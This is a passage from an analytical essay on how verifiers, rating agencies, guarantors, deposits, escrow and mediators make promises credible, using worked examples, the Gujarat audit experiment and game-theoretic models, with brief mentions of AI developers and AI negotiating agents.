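A verifier may even have to charge more than the profit-maximizing monopoly fee to stay honest. If the mechanic raises his fee to $5,800, he earns slightly less, about $2,440 per van. But fewer owners buy valuations, so the vans sold without a valuation are better on average and sell for $5,800. The owner of a worthless van now gains only $14,200 from a false certificate. A mechanic whose future is worth 5.9 periods' earnings would take the bribe at the profit-maximizing fee but refuse it at the higher one.

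In the model, a verifier with no power over a seller can also be more believable than the seller himself. Suppose the same ten owners take turns selling vans, and each tries to build his own reputation for honesty. An owner with a worthless van gains $20,000 by claiming that it is perfect. His future honest sales, one in every ten periods, are worth only about $5,400 to him today. The mechanic does business with all ten owners, so he has $22,500 at stake, and a dishonest owner can offer him at most $15,000 to lie. As Strausz puts it, the certifier accumulates the long-run gains from honesty across all its clients but can collect only one client's gain from cheating at a time.

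The prospect of losing future fees keeps the mechanic honest only if buyers find out when he lies. If only half of his false certificates came to light, each lie would cost him an average of $11,250 in future fees instead of $22,500, and he would take the bribe. Strausz assumes that buyers always discover the truth, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The assumption is reasonable for a used van, because a faulty one breaks down within weeks. It is much less reasonable for a promise to guard against a rare accident, because a broken promise may go unnoticed for years.

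Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's false accounts, had one of the most valuable reputations in its business. Strausz notes that the firm allegedly received lucrative contracts for other work instead of direct bribes. The scandal destroyed the firm, which is the punishment the model predicts, but the prospect of it had not kept the firm honest. Verifiers can also cheat to save work. In January 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle after it emerged that a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for BSE, or mad cow disease.

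After Enron, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services that American auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Strausz warns that this might make capture more likely, because an auditor with less future income has less to lose. His argument holds for income that depends on the auditor's public reputation. But a consulting contract that the client can cancel after an honest report gives the auditor a reason to lie, and is also a convenient way to pay a bribe. Which effect is larger depends on the contracts and can't be determined from his model.

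### Shopping for a good rating

A promisor can also get a misleading report without corrupting anyone. Suppose a rater who honestly examines a bad bond mistakes it for a good one 20 per cent of the time, and that raters make their mistakes independently. If the issuer can ask two raters and publish only the better result, a bad bond gets a good rating 36 per cent of the time. With five raters, the figure is 67 per cent.

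*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) includes this kind of shopping in a model of credit rating agencies, the firms that gave top marks to many mortgage-based securities that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. In the model, agencies also understate risk to attract business, and some investors take ratings at face value. Their trust matters because an investor who understood these incentives would discount a lone favourable rating. The paper finds that an agency inflates ratings more when more investors are trusting or when it expects to lose less from a damaged reputation.

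For given rating standards, two agencies serve investors worse than one in this model, because the issuer can shop between them for a better rating. Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they learn the rating and that every rating an agency produces become public. Paying first removes the agency's reward for a flattering rating, and publication stops the issuer from hiding unflattering ones. Of the parts of independence, these reforms address payment and publication but still let the issuer choose its agency.

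It may still make sense for the promisor to request the check. Stahl and Strausz (2012) argue in *Certification in Concentrated Markets* that society does better when the seller asks for certification than when the buyer does, because the seller's willingness to submit to it is informative. But asking for an inspection is different from choosing the inspector. A builder who lets the buyer send any inspector reveals more about his work than one who has a friend inspect it.

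Two studies of ratings support the suspicion that payment affects judgement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) mention one in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. It found that, within a single rating agency, staff who monitored existing ratings were more accurate than staff who dealt with new business. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study could assign payment arrangements at random, so other differences may explain part of the results.

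### The experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues used random assignment in a study with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state's High Court had introduced environmental audits in 1996. Every year, plants that might pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

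The audit system had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify them for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

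The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233 in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept him.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
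3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely his readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system to check its auditors' reports. The auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for airborne dust, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just under the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with about a fifth of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as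 legal.

Under the new rules, the rate of such false reports fell by about 80 per cent. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new rules, so a change in the auditors' character was not the main reason for the fall. The Gujarat result suggests that auditors' reports can change quickly when the client no longer chooses and pays them, even if, as earlier researchers argued, auditors are psychologically unable to remain impartial when they are deeply involved with a client.

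Since all the new rules applied together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution levels reported under the new rules rose sharply when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but no comparison group had the other reforms without the bonuses. The rules also support each other. Without repeat readings, auditors might have kept the higher pay without auditing more accurately, or passed it back to the plant.

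About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules raise the overall estimate. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

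### Honest reports without a regulator

The auditors in Gujarat could not punish anyone, but the regulator that received their reports could. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. Better reports therefore increased the existing risk of punishment for a plant that was breaking the rules. In the inequality *v* + *pqc* ≥ *g*, the reform raised *p* where *q* and *c* were already substantial.

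When its own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator responded with a closure warning or a disconnection less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with over 70 per cent for readings more than ten times the limit. The reductions in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

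In the experiment, auditors became more honest about both small and large violations, but the plants seem to have cleaned up only where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. Plants with moderate violations may also have found it harder or more expensive to improve, so this pattern is not conclusive. Still, it suggests that without a regulator, honest reports will change little unless customers, investors or courts act on them.

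A regulator also made the auditors' independence possible by requiring the plants, in a letter, to accept auditors they had not chosen. Without such an authority, a promisor has to agree to give up its control over the auditor, as an AI developer does when it invites an assessor in on terms it cannot later change. A promisor may well agree if it badly needs others to believe it, but those with the most to hide have the least reason to agree. Paying auditors from a central pool does not by itself give them the right to enter a building.

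Punishing the verifier for mistakes can backfire. Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, in *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market*, model organisations that must have certifiers confirm their statements. Where organisations need certification at almost any price, making certifiers more liable for errors in effect reduces outsiders' trust. Making the organisation itself liable for false statements strongly deters such statements and increases trust.

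### When a biased messenger is more believable

Mediators often warn one side in a dispute that the other is ready to fight, and advise it to give way. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) finds that a mediator who cares only about peace is not credible when saying this. The finding is a reason to doubt the earlier suggestion that a verifier should have as little connection as possible with the parties.

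Suppose a government must decide whether to give up territory it values at 30. Giving it up would prevent war, which would mean a loss of 50. If the government stands firm, the risk of war is 20 per cent against a weak opponent and 80 per cent against a strong one. Against a weak opponent, the average loss from standing firm is 10, which is less than the 30 lost by giving up the territory. Against a strong opponent it is 40, so the government would do better to give way. The government doesn't know whether its opponent is weak or strong, but a mediator does.

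The mediator would also lose 50 in a war, and it does not care who owns the territory. It therefore loses nothing from a concession, but loses 10 or 40 on average if the government stands firm. Whatever it knows, it prefers to say that the opponent is strong. The government can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even if the warning is true.

By contrast, the government can believe an ally that would itself lose 20 if the government gave up the territory. If the opponent is weak, the ally would rather risk an average loss of 10 than accept a certain loss of 20, so it tells the government to stand firm. If the opponent is strong, the ally would rather lose 20 than 40, so it advises a concession. In this example, any mediator that would lose between 10 and 40 from the concession is honest. One that would lose more than 40 always urges the government to stand firm, so its advice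 is as useless as that of a mediator that always urges a concession.

In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's military ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. "Why are you telling me this?" Galtieri replied. "The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain would fight. In 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd argues that he did so because Russia was known to favour Serbia and had no wish to frighten it needlessly.

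The two cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Milošević had also endured almost three months of bombing, and Kydd cites another scholar who doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the invasion threat mattered much. A study of crises between 1918 and 1988 found that states which challenged others did worse when the mediator was their own ally. This fits the idea that allies can persuade them to make concessions, but an ally may also apply pressure in other ways, such as withholding aid, so the finding does not show that honesty was the reason.

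The mediator in the model also has only one conversation. A mediator who hopes to work on many disputes has a reputation to protect, like Strausz's certifier, and might be honest without being on anyone's side. For this to work, the parties would have to find out later whether the mediator had told the truth. That is difficult when a concession prevents the war, because nobody then learns whether the opponent would have fought.

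Bias helps when the listener knows that the verifier favours her and the news is something a friend would have no reason to invent. If the homeowner's brother is a surveyor and tells her that the builder has kept his promise and is owed the final payment, she can believe him. She has little reason to believe the same news from the builder's cousin, who would say it whether or not it was true. But if the cousin admits that the roof leaks, she should take that very seriously.

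A verifier that sides with the beneficiary is especially convincing when it reports that all is well, but its warnings are easier to dismiss. It may also be refused access. Suppose a builder needs a homeowner to believe that her roof is sound. Her brother is the best person to tell her so, but a builder who expects him to invent faults will not let him inspect it.

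## Assets put at risk: sureties, deposits and mediators

If the homeowner can't find an inspector she believes, she may still find someone who promises to pay her if the builder fails. That promise is a guaranty, and lawyers often call the person who makes it a surety. Unlike an insurer who only refunds the homeowner's 15, a surety may also change the builder's incentives, if the surety can influence him before he breaks his promise or make him pay afterwards.

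### Why a lender wants a guarantor

A bank that fears a borrower will default can charge him more interest. If it asks for a guarantor instead, she bears the cost of that risk, so moving the risk does not by itself make the loan cheaper. Katz (1999), in *An Economic Analysis of the Guaranty Contract*, argues that creditors should prefer a guaranteed loan only when the guarantor can monitor the debtor more cheaply than they can. His definition of monitoring covers everything that lowers the expected cost of default, including checks before the loan, supervision during it and collection afterwards.

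In his main example, someone wants to borrow $10,000 for a year. The bank has cash available but doesn't know the borrower well, and sees a 15 per cent risk of default. Suppose the possible guarantor is the borrower's mother, who can reduce the risk to 10 per cent. Her savings are in her house, and turning them into cash would cost another 10 per cent. If she guarantees the loan instead of making it, she needs the cash only if her son defaults, so the expected cost of raising it falls to 1 per cent. The table gives each cost as a percentage of the loan.

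| Arrangement | Safe interest rate | Monitoring | Default | Raising cash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank lends alone | 4 | 1 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| The mother lends alone | 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| The bank lends and the mother guarantees | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 16 |
| The bank lends and a stranger guarantees | 4 | 1 | 15 | 1.5 | 21.5 |

The mother's guarantee is worthwhile if the extra cost of a three-sided deal is less than 4 per cent. The last row, which extends Katz's example, replaces her with a stranger who is no better than the bank at preventing default. The loan costs more with the stranger's guarantee than with no guarantee.

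This supports the view that a guarantor with no hold over the promisor adds nothing, but only for a lender who can bear the loss. A bank with thousands of loans can absorb one default, whereas a homeowner may gladly pay extra to avoid a single ruinous loss. Some guarantors also want to subsidise the borrower, as the United States did when it guaranteed $10 billion of Israeli loans in 1992. Katz adds another possible motive, which is to shift risk onto the guarantor's other creditors, who may not know that the guarantee exists.

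Most guarantors in ordinary commerce have some hold over the debtor. Parents can reduce future gifts, and their children feel guilty about owing them money. A bank that issues a standby letter of credit, which promises to pay a lender if the bank's customer defaults, can call in the customer's other loans or damage his reputation with other lenders. In construction, one specialist surety can check the contractor's finances so that the subcontractors don't each have to.

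A guarantor may also be the person most likely to profit from a default. The owner of a company could move borrowed money out of it and leave the lender with a claim against a company that can't repay. If the owner has personally guaranteed the loan, the lender can pursue the owner for the money, which reduces *g*, the gain from breaking the promise.

The bank could instead lend to the mother and let her lend to her son. But a guarantee gives the bank a direct claim on the son, which is useful if the bank is good at collecting some kinds of debt or if the mother might go bankrupt. The bank also keeps some reason to be careful, because under the usual American rules the guarantor can escape liability for any extra loss the lender causes her, for example by neglecting the collateral. But many commercial guarantors waive this protection in advance.

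### How the guarantor recovers her money

A guarantor who pays the lender can normally turn to the debtor. Katz describes three rights that protect her in American common law:

- **Reimbursement.** The debtor owes her what she paid, plus reasonable expenses.
- **Subrogation.** If she pays the whole debt, she takes over the creditor's rights, including any claim on particular property.
- **Exoneration.** She can demand that the debtor perform before she has paid anything.

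Recourse gives a surety leverage over the builder because it can recover from him what it pays the homeowner. Suppose the surety refunds the homeowner's 15 and then recovers all of it. Walking away now leaves the builder with −4 instead of 11, so he does the work. Recovery doesn't have to be certain. The builder's promise was 6 short of being credible, so a 40 per cent chance of having to repay the full 15, which is an expected loss of 6, is just enough.

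If the builder has spent the money and owns nothing, the right to reimbursement is worthless. The surety may still be able to refuse him future bonds. When Katz wrote, federal law required performance bonds on all federal public works, so a contractor no surety would back could not get that work. Being refused bonds would not matter to a roofer who never needs one.

A surety can sometimes deliver what the contractor promised. In Katz's example of a school building, she must finish the job if the contractor does not, and she then collects the contract price in his place. The school district is much better protected than it would be without her, although the contractor's own promise may be no more credible.

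### American corporate loans

Large American banks give the Federal Reserve detailed reports on their corporate loans. Beyhaghi (2021), in *Third-Party Credit Guarantees and the Cost of Debt*, used these reports to study 148,590 loans made between 2012 and 2018, drawn from credit commitments of at least $1 million. Third parties guaranteed 46 per cent of the loans at least in part, and 42 per cent in full.

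Banks are more likely to ask risky firms for a guarantor, which would distort a simple comparison of guaranteed and unguaranteed loans. Beyhaghi therefore compared loans that the same bank made to the same firm in the same quarter, some with a guarantee and some without, and adjusted for differences in size, length, collateral and other terms. The guaranteed loans had interest rates 0.12 percentage points lower, against an average of 3.29 per cent. On a loan of $10 million, that saves the borrower $12,000 a year.

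Guaranteed loans were also 2.5 percentage points less likely to fall at least 30 days behind on payments, which is a large difference when only 2.6 per cent of loans did so. The estimate narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The reason for the difference is also unclear. The borrower may have worked harder to pay, it may have paid the guaranteed loan first and delayed paying the other, or the guarantor may have made the payment. Only the first would mean the firm had become more reliable overall.

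The effect on interest rates depended heavily on who gave the guarantee. Beyhaghi distinguished between types of guarantor in a smaller set of about 5,200 loans without collateral.

| Guarantor | Reduction in interest rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| US government agency | 2.50 |
| Parent company or another firm in the group | 0.29 |
| Individual, usually an owner or manager | 0.05, not distinguishable from zero |

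Owners and managers earned almost no discount on interest rates for their guarantees, though they should have earned the largest if lenders mainly valued a guarantor's hold over the borrower, because they run the firm. They usually have much of their wealth in the firm, so they are likely to be short of money just when it defaults. A government agency may have far less influence over the firm, but it can always pay. Interest rates therefore seem to reflect mostly how well a guarantee protects the lender, and to show little about whether the borrower will keep its promise.

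The study does not fully establish cause and effect. Comparing loans to the same firm removes differences between firms, but the bank and the firm still chose which loans to guarantee, possibly for reasons that the data don't record. Only about a sixth of the loans came from borrowers with more than one loan from the same bank in the same quarter. Beyhaghi checked whether the borrowers whose loans he could compare were unusually risky and found no sign that this had exaggerated the discount, but that check doesn't address the choice between a firm's own loans. The estimates may also be too low, because a parent company that rescues its subsidiary helps repay the unguaranteed loans too.

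Many of these guarantors are also third parties only in the legal sense. The most common is the borrower's own parent company, which benefits from the loan. Some parent companies offer only a "comfort letter", which declares that they will do nothing to endanger the subsidiary's finances. Lenders generally cannot enforce such a letter in court.

### Losses that money cannot repair

A guarantor can pay only what she has. When Penn Square Bank failed in 1982, many holders of its standby letters of credit had trouble collecting. The risk that a guarantor can't pay is greatest when the same event ruins both her and the debtor, as when a company's owner has guaranteed its debts and owns little besides the company.

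Limited assets also weaken the guarantor's reason to monitor, as Katz notes. Suppose a badly built roof could collapse and do damage worth 200, and the guarantor owns 50. She can have the work inspected for 3, which would lower the chance of a collapse by two percentage points and prevent an average loss of 4. But she can lose at most 50, so the inspection is worth only 1 to her and she doesn't order it. A collapse is then more likely, and its victims would recover at most a quarter of their losses.

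Money can't compensate someone who has died under the roof, a rebel army that was destroyed after it disarmed, or a kidnapper whose freed prisoner got him jailed for life. In these cases a payment can help surviving relatives or punish the offender, but it can't put the beneficiary back where she was. Insurance for harm done by AI systems has the same two limits.

Deterrence can require much less money than compensation. The guarantor needs assets as large as the harm to compensate the victims, but the builder only has to expect to lose slightly more than he gains by cheating, and that gain may be tiny compared with the harm. If he saves 10 by using rotten battens and risks a disaster costing 10,000, a reliable penalty of just over 10 is enough to deter him. A promisor that can't pay for the damage may therefore still be able to pledge enough to make its promise credible.

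### Deposits and hostages

Someone who holds the builder's deposit can punish him just by keeping the money, whereas a licensing board has to find him and take him through a hearing before it can collect a fine. Holding a deposit therefore raises *q*, the chance that punishment follows proof.

But the holder may keep the deposit when the builder has done nothing wrong. Let *D* be the deposit, *p* the chance that he loses it if he walks away, and *f* the chance that he loses it even though he does the work. Working then gives him 5 − *fD*, and walking away gives him 11 − *pD*. He does the work if

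(*p* − *f*) × *D* ≥ 6

| Chance of losing it after cheating (*p*) | Chance of losing it after working (*f*) | Smallest deposit that deters him | What he then gets by working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 4.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 15 | −2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | None | – |

In the third row, a builder who agreed to the deposit would do the work, but he turns the job down because he would lose money on it. In the last row, he loses the deposit whatever he does, so he has no reason to work. The homeowner therefore needs a holder who returns the deposit to an honest builder as reliably as he withholds it from a dishonest one. She is a poor choice for this role because she would gain 7.5 by finding an excuse to keep the deposit.

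The economist Oliver Williamson studied this problem between businesses in his 1983 article *Credible Commitments*, looking at suppliers who must buy special equipment to serve one customer. Suppose a special machine costs 100 and would fetch only 40 if the customer cancelled the order. The supplier may refuse to buy it, or may buy a general-purpose machine that makes the parts at a higher cost. If the customer pledges 60, which he forfeits if he cancels, the supplier can safely buy the special machine. The customer will still cancel if going ahead would cost him more than 60, which is sensible because the order is then worth less than the money saved by cancelling it.

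Williamson pointed out that such a pledge helps the supplier choose whom to deal with, because customers who expect to cancel are reluctant to offer one, and that after the deal it gives the customer a reason to go through with the order.

He also argued that a king who loves two daughters equally should send as a hostage the one his rival will be less tempted to keep. Either daughter would restrain the king equally well, but the rival is more likely to return that one. The safest pledge is valuable to the person who gives it and nearly worthless to the person who holds it. Cash is a poor pledge by this standard because it is worth the same to everyone. The confession that Schelling's prisoner made to his kidnapper meets the standard, since publishing it would ruin the prisoner and earn the kidnapper nothing.

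Collateral is a common business version of the hostage, although the borrower usually keeps using the asset. About three-quarters of the loans in Beyhaghi's data had collateral. Banks expected to lose 7.9 percentage points less of a loan after a default if it had collateral, but only 0.8 points less if it had a guarantor. Collateral had no detectable effect on late payment, while a guarantee seemed to reduce it. The difference between these two estimates could easily be due to chance. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a borrower with something to lose will pay on time.

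Guarantors are most useful to promisors who have no suitable asset to post as a deposit. Beyhaghi found that small firms in counties where property prices grew least were less likely to pledge property and about 5 percentage points more likely to find a guarantor.

### Escrow

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and releases it when agreed conditions are met. If an agent holds the homeowner's 15 until the roof is finished, the builder has no reason to walk away. But he must now spend 10 on labour and materials before he receives anything, so he needs protection from her.

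How well escrow protects the builder and the homeowner depends on who decides that the roof is finished. If the agent returns the money whenever the homeowner complains, she can get her roof for free. She is no safer than when she paid the builder directly if the agent pays whenever he asks. Some agreements require both signatures, so that neither side can take the money alone. But once the builder has spent 10 on the work, the homeowner can refuse to sign unless he gives her a discount, and he may accept 8 rather than leave all 15 in escrow. The best solution is an agent who can inspect the roof, or who must follow the report of someone who can. Escrow can replace the power to punish, but it still depends on honest information about the work.

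The escrow agent may himself be tempted to disappear with the money. The prospect of future fees may keep a certifier honest when a single client offers a bribe, but an escrow agent may hold every client's money at once. Suppose he holds 15 for each of 20 homeowners, or 300 in all, and values his future fees at nine periods' income. He would have to charge each client at least 1.67 per period, about 11 per cent of the client's deposit, for honesty to be as profitable as theft. Few customers would pay that much, so an agent usually needs some other restraint to be trustworthy, such as a regulator or a bond of his own.

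### Mediators who act for both sides

The escrow agent makes the homeowner's payment for her, according to a rule that both sides know. Game theorists have generalised this idea to third parties, called mediators, who can act for everyone involved. *Mediators in position auctions* defines a mediator as a reliable entity that plays for those who authorise it, in a way specified in advance. The mediator cannot enforce anything, and any player can ignore it and play directly.

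A prisoner's dilemma shows what putting assets at risk adds. Two players each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets nothing. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

Now a mediator offers to play for anyone who wishes. It announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate their choice to it, and defect for the one who delegates if only one does. The table gives the row player's payoffs.

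| | The other delegates | The other cooperates directly | The other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate directly | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Defect directly | 1 | 6 | 1 |

If the other player delegates, delegating earns 4, defecting earns 1 and cooperating directly earns nothing, so mutual delegation is an equilibrium. Delegating is also never worse than either alternative, whatever the other player does. Both players can still end up defecting directly, because neither would gain by being the only one to delegate, but they have no good reason to choose that outcome.

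Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Strong mediated equilibrium*, studied agreements that withstand deviations by groups as well as by individuals. Mutual defection in the original game is not such an agreement, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation withstands both kinds of deviation, since neither player can gain alone and no joint change of plan gives both of them more than 4.

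The mediator lets the players use leverage they already have over each other by making each player's cooperation conditional on the other's. The players could not do this when they moved at the same time. With the mediator, a player who tries to exploit the other gets 1 instead of 6 because the other player defects. The mediator has no money and uses none of its own resources to punish anyone.

Players could try to do without a mediator by writing computer programs that read each other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* discusses this approach, which Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, and warns that commitments conditional on other commitments can become circular. If each program is written to cooperate if the other one will, both can cooperate or both can defect without violating their instructions. A mediator avoids this circularity because it needs to know only who has delegated.

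The mediator's threat can let one stubborn or careless player spoil the outcome for a larger group. If nine players out of ten delegate, the mediator punishes the tenth by defecting for the other nine. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) offers a gentler rule. Each player names an action and says whether the mediator may change it. The mediator then looks for the actions that give the delegating players the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who choose to defect but delegate end up cooperating, which gives them 4 each instead of 1. If only one delegates, the mediator does not change that player's choice to defect.

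### Promised payments that nobody collects

A mediator with money can sometimes change what people do without spending any of it. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025), a paper on the design of AI agents, gives the example of two parties whose software agents must negotiate in the same format. If both use ordinary language, the first party gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both use a structured format, the payoffs are reversed. The parties may fail to coordinate on a format, in which case each loses 2.

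The mediator promises the first party a bonus of 6 if it chooses ordinary language and the second does not. The first party now gets 4 instead of −2 in that case, so ordinary language is its best choice whatever the second does. The second can work this out and also chooses ordinary language, so they coordinate and the mediator never pays the bonus.

The promised bonus only has to settle which format the two parties use, because neither gains by switching once they expect to use the same one. The builder, however, gains 6 by breaking his promise even when the homeowner has done exactly what he asked, so a mediator who wanted to reward him for keeping it would actually have to pay him 6 every time.

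The parties must also believe that the mediator could pay. Madmon and Tennenholtz think this is plausible on commercial platforms that already charge for computing or access, because the platform can adjust those prices. Open-source systems often have no central authority that can impose or enforce payments.

### What delegation requires

A player must not be able to take back the right to act after giving it to the mediator. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma have delegated and one secretly regains control just before the mediator moves. That player can defect while the mediator still cooperates for the other, and so gets 6 instead of 4. If both players can do this, both will defect and get 1 each. A bank transfer that the sender can reverse, or a joint army whose units still obey their old commanders, has the same flaw.

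Someone must also be able to see who has delegated. Suppose the mediator has probability *s* of detecting a player who only pretends to delegate. The pretender gets 1 when caught and 6 otherwise, for an average of 6 − 5*s*. Honest delegation gives 4, so a player does better by pretending if *s* is below 0.4. A signed form may not be enough evidence of delegation, because a company that hands over one account might keep trading through another. The players also need to know that the mediator will follow its announced rule, because each relies on what the mediator will do with the other's move.

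Some actions cannot be delegated. A homeowner can let an agent make her payment, but her builder can't transfer the roofing work to the agent. The agent can hold money as security for the builder's work, but someone then has to inspect the roof to determine whether the work was done properly.

Finally, people will delegate only if they expect to gain by it. In another example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two parties choose AI agents to bargain over a contract, and each ends up with 3.90. If a platform bans a tool that strengthens the second party's bargaining position, the first party's payoff rises to 4.62 and the second party's falls to 3.85. The total is higher, but the second party would not agree, so the platform needs the power to impose the ban. A mediator without that power could offer to choose stronger models for both parties and leave out the tool, which would give them 3.91 and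 4.23. Both could accept this, but the first party would gain only 0.01, so even a small mediator's fee would make it refuse.

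## Why a party refuses intermediaries and deals directly

A party may refuse a mediator to avoid the fee, but builders also refuse free inspectors, and governments refuse peace envoys who offer to work for free. A party may have at least six reasons to refuse a third party, and only one of them is a wish to stay free to cheat. Outsiders often assume that reason, sometimes correctly, because they think anyone who meant to keep a promise would welcome a witness.

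### Six reasons to refuse

A party may refuse an intermediary that can't bind the other side. A tenant who wants a boiler mended may ignore the letting agent and ring the landlord, because the agent can pass on the landlord's promise but can't make the landlord keep it. An intermediary's usefulness is limited by the weaker of its relationships with the two sides, so the tenant loses little by leaving the agent out.

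A party may deal directly because an intermediary would take a share or has aims of its own. A woman who sells her house for $400,000 through an agent charging 5 per cent gives up $20,000, so she may sell directly if she already knows a buyer. In November 1977 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, flew to Jerusalem while the United States and the Soviet Union were still preparing a peace conference. At that conference, Moscow and Syria could have held up a deal that suited Egypt. Sadat still accepted American mediation at Camp David the following year.

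A party may also refuse an intermediary to protect its secrets. In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with United Nations weapons inspectors, and many governments concluded that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion of 2003, American investigators found no stockpiles. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interrogator that he had feared showing Iran how weak he was.

Accepting a mediator can concede status to an opponent. *Committing to Bargain* (Danneman 2013), a study of mediation in civil wars, cites earlier research that lists recognition and legitimacy among the benefits a party can get from mediation even if it doesn't want a settlement. A government that negotiates with rebels in front of a foreign diplomat treats them as more than criminals, so it may refuse mediation even if it would keep any agreement they reached.

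Sometimes only the other side can give the party what it wants. For example, a man who wants an apology from his brother doesn't get one when a cousin assures him that the brother is sorry.

Finally, a party that wants to stall has good reason to avoid any intermediary who could punish it for doing so. In the 1660s, during a naval war with the Dutch, Charles II of England opened peace talks and told his envoy to drag them out. As Danneman recounts, Charles wanted time to find a loan or an alliance in France and rebuild his fleet. The Dutch leader, Johan de Witt, realized this and sent a force up the Thames, which burned many of the best English ships at anchor.

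The tenant bypasses the agent because the agent has too little power, while someone like Charles avoids a strong mediator because the mediator has too much. Since these opposite motives both lead to refusal, refusal alone doesn't show which one a party has.

### What a refusal reveals

How much an outsider can learn from a refusal depends on how often honest promisors refuse the same offer compared with dishonest ones. If 100 promisors mean to keep their word (the keepers) and 100 do not (the breakers), someone who knows nothing else about a particular promisor should put the chance that it is a keeper at one in two.

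If all of them are offered a guarantor who has no power, and half the keepers and half the breakers refuse, the refusers are 50 keepers and 50 breakers. The chance that a refuser is acting in good faith is still one in two, and it would be the same if 5 per cent or 95 per cent of each group refused.

Suppose 200 promisors are offered an effective verifier, and half of them will keep their promises while half will break them. If 20 per cent of the keepers and 80 per cent of the breakers refuse, only 20 of the 100 who refuse are keepers. A refusal therefore lowers the chance of good faith from one in two to one in five. In general, the odds of good faith after a refusal are the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of the keepers' refusal rate to the breakers'. Here, even odds become 1 to 4.

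| Third party on offer | Keepers who refuse | Breakers who refuse | Chance that a refuser is a keeper | Chance that an accepter is a keeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor with no power | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effective verifier | 20% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Effective verifier whose presence costs status | 70% | 90% | 44% | 75% |
| Powerless mediator who makes stalling easier | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

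In the third row, most promisors who would keep their promise have another reason to refuse a verifier, so refusal is only weak evidence that a promisor will break it. Acceptance is still evidence that the promisor will keep it, because they have accepted a loss of status to let the verifier in.

The result also depends on prior trust in the promisor. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of its good faith should still be about 69 per cent sure after it refuses the effective verifier in the second row.

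In the last row, breakers want this mediator more than keepers do, which reverses the usual inference. This can happen when talks bring a ceasefire. During Sri Lanka's civil war, the Tamil Tigers, a rebel group, started four rounds of talks. According to Danneman, they used each ceasefire to recruit, tax and import arms, then returned to war with a surprise attack. Beardsley (2009), in *Intervention Without Leverage*, examines why mediators without leverage are so common and finds that they are more likely when a party has strong incentives to stall, for example because the balance of power is shifting. The paper uses the 2002 Sri Lankan ceasefire, which Norway brokered, as a case.

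Honest parties may also prefer a weak mediator. In Danneman's account of Beardsley's argument, a party that suspects its enemy of stalling may want a mediator it can walk away from with few consequences. Accepting a weak mediator therefore proves neither bad faith nor good faith.

### What the party offers instead

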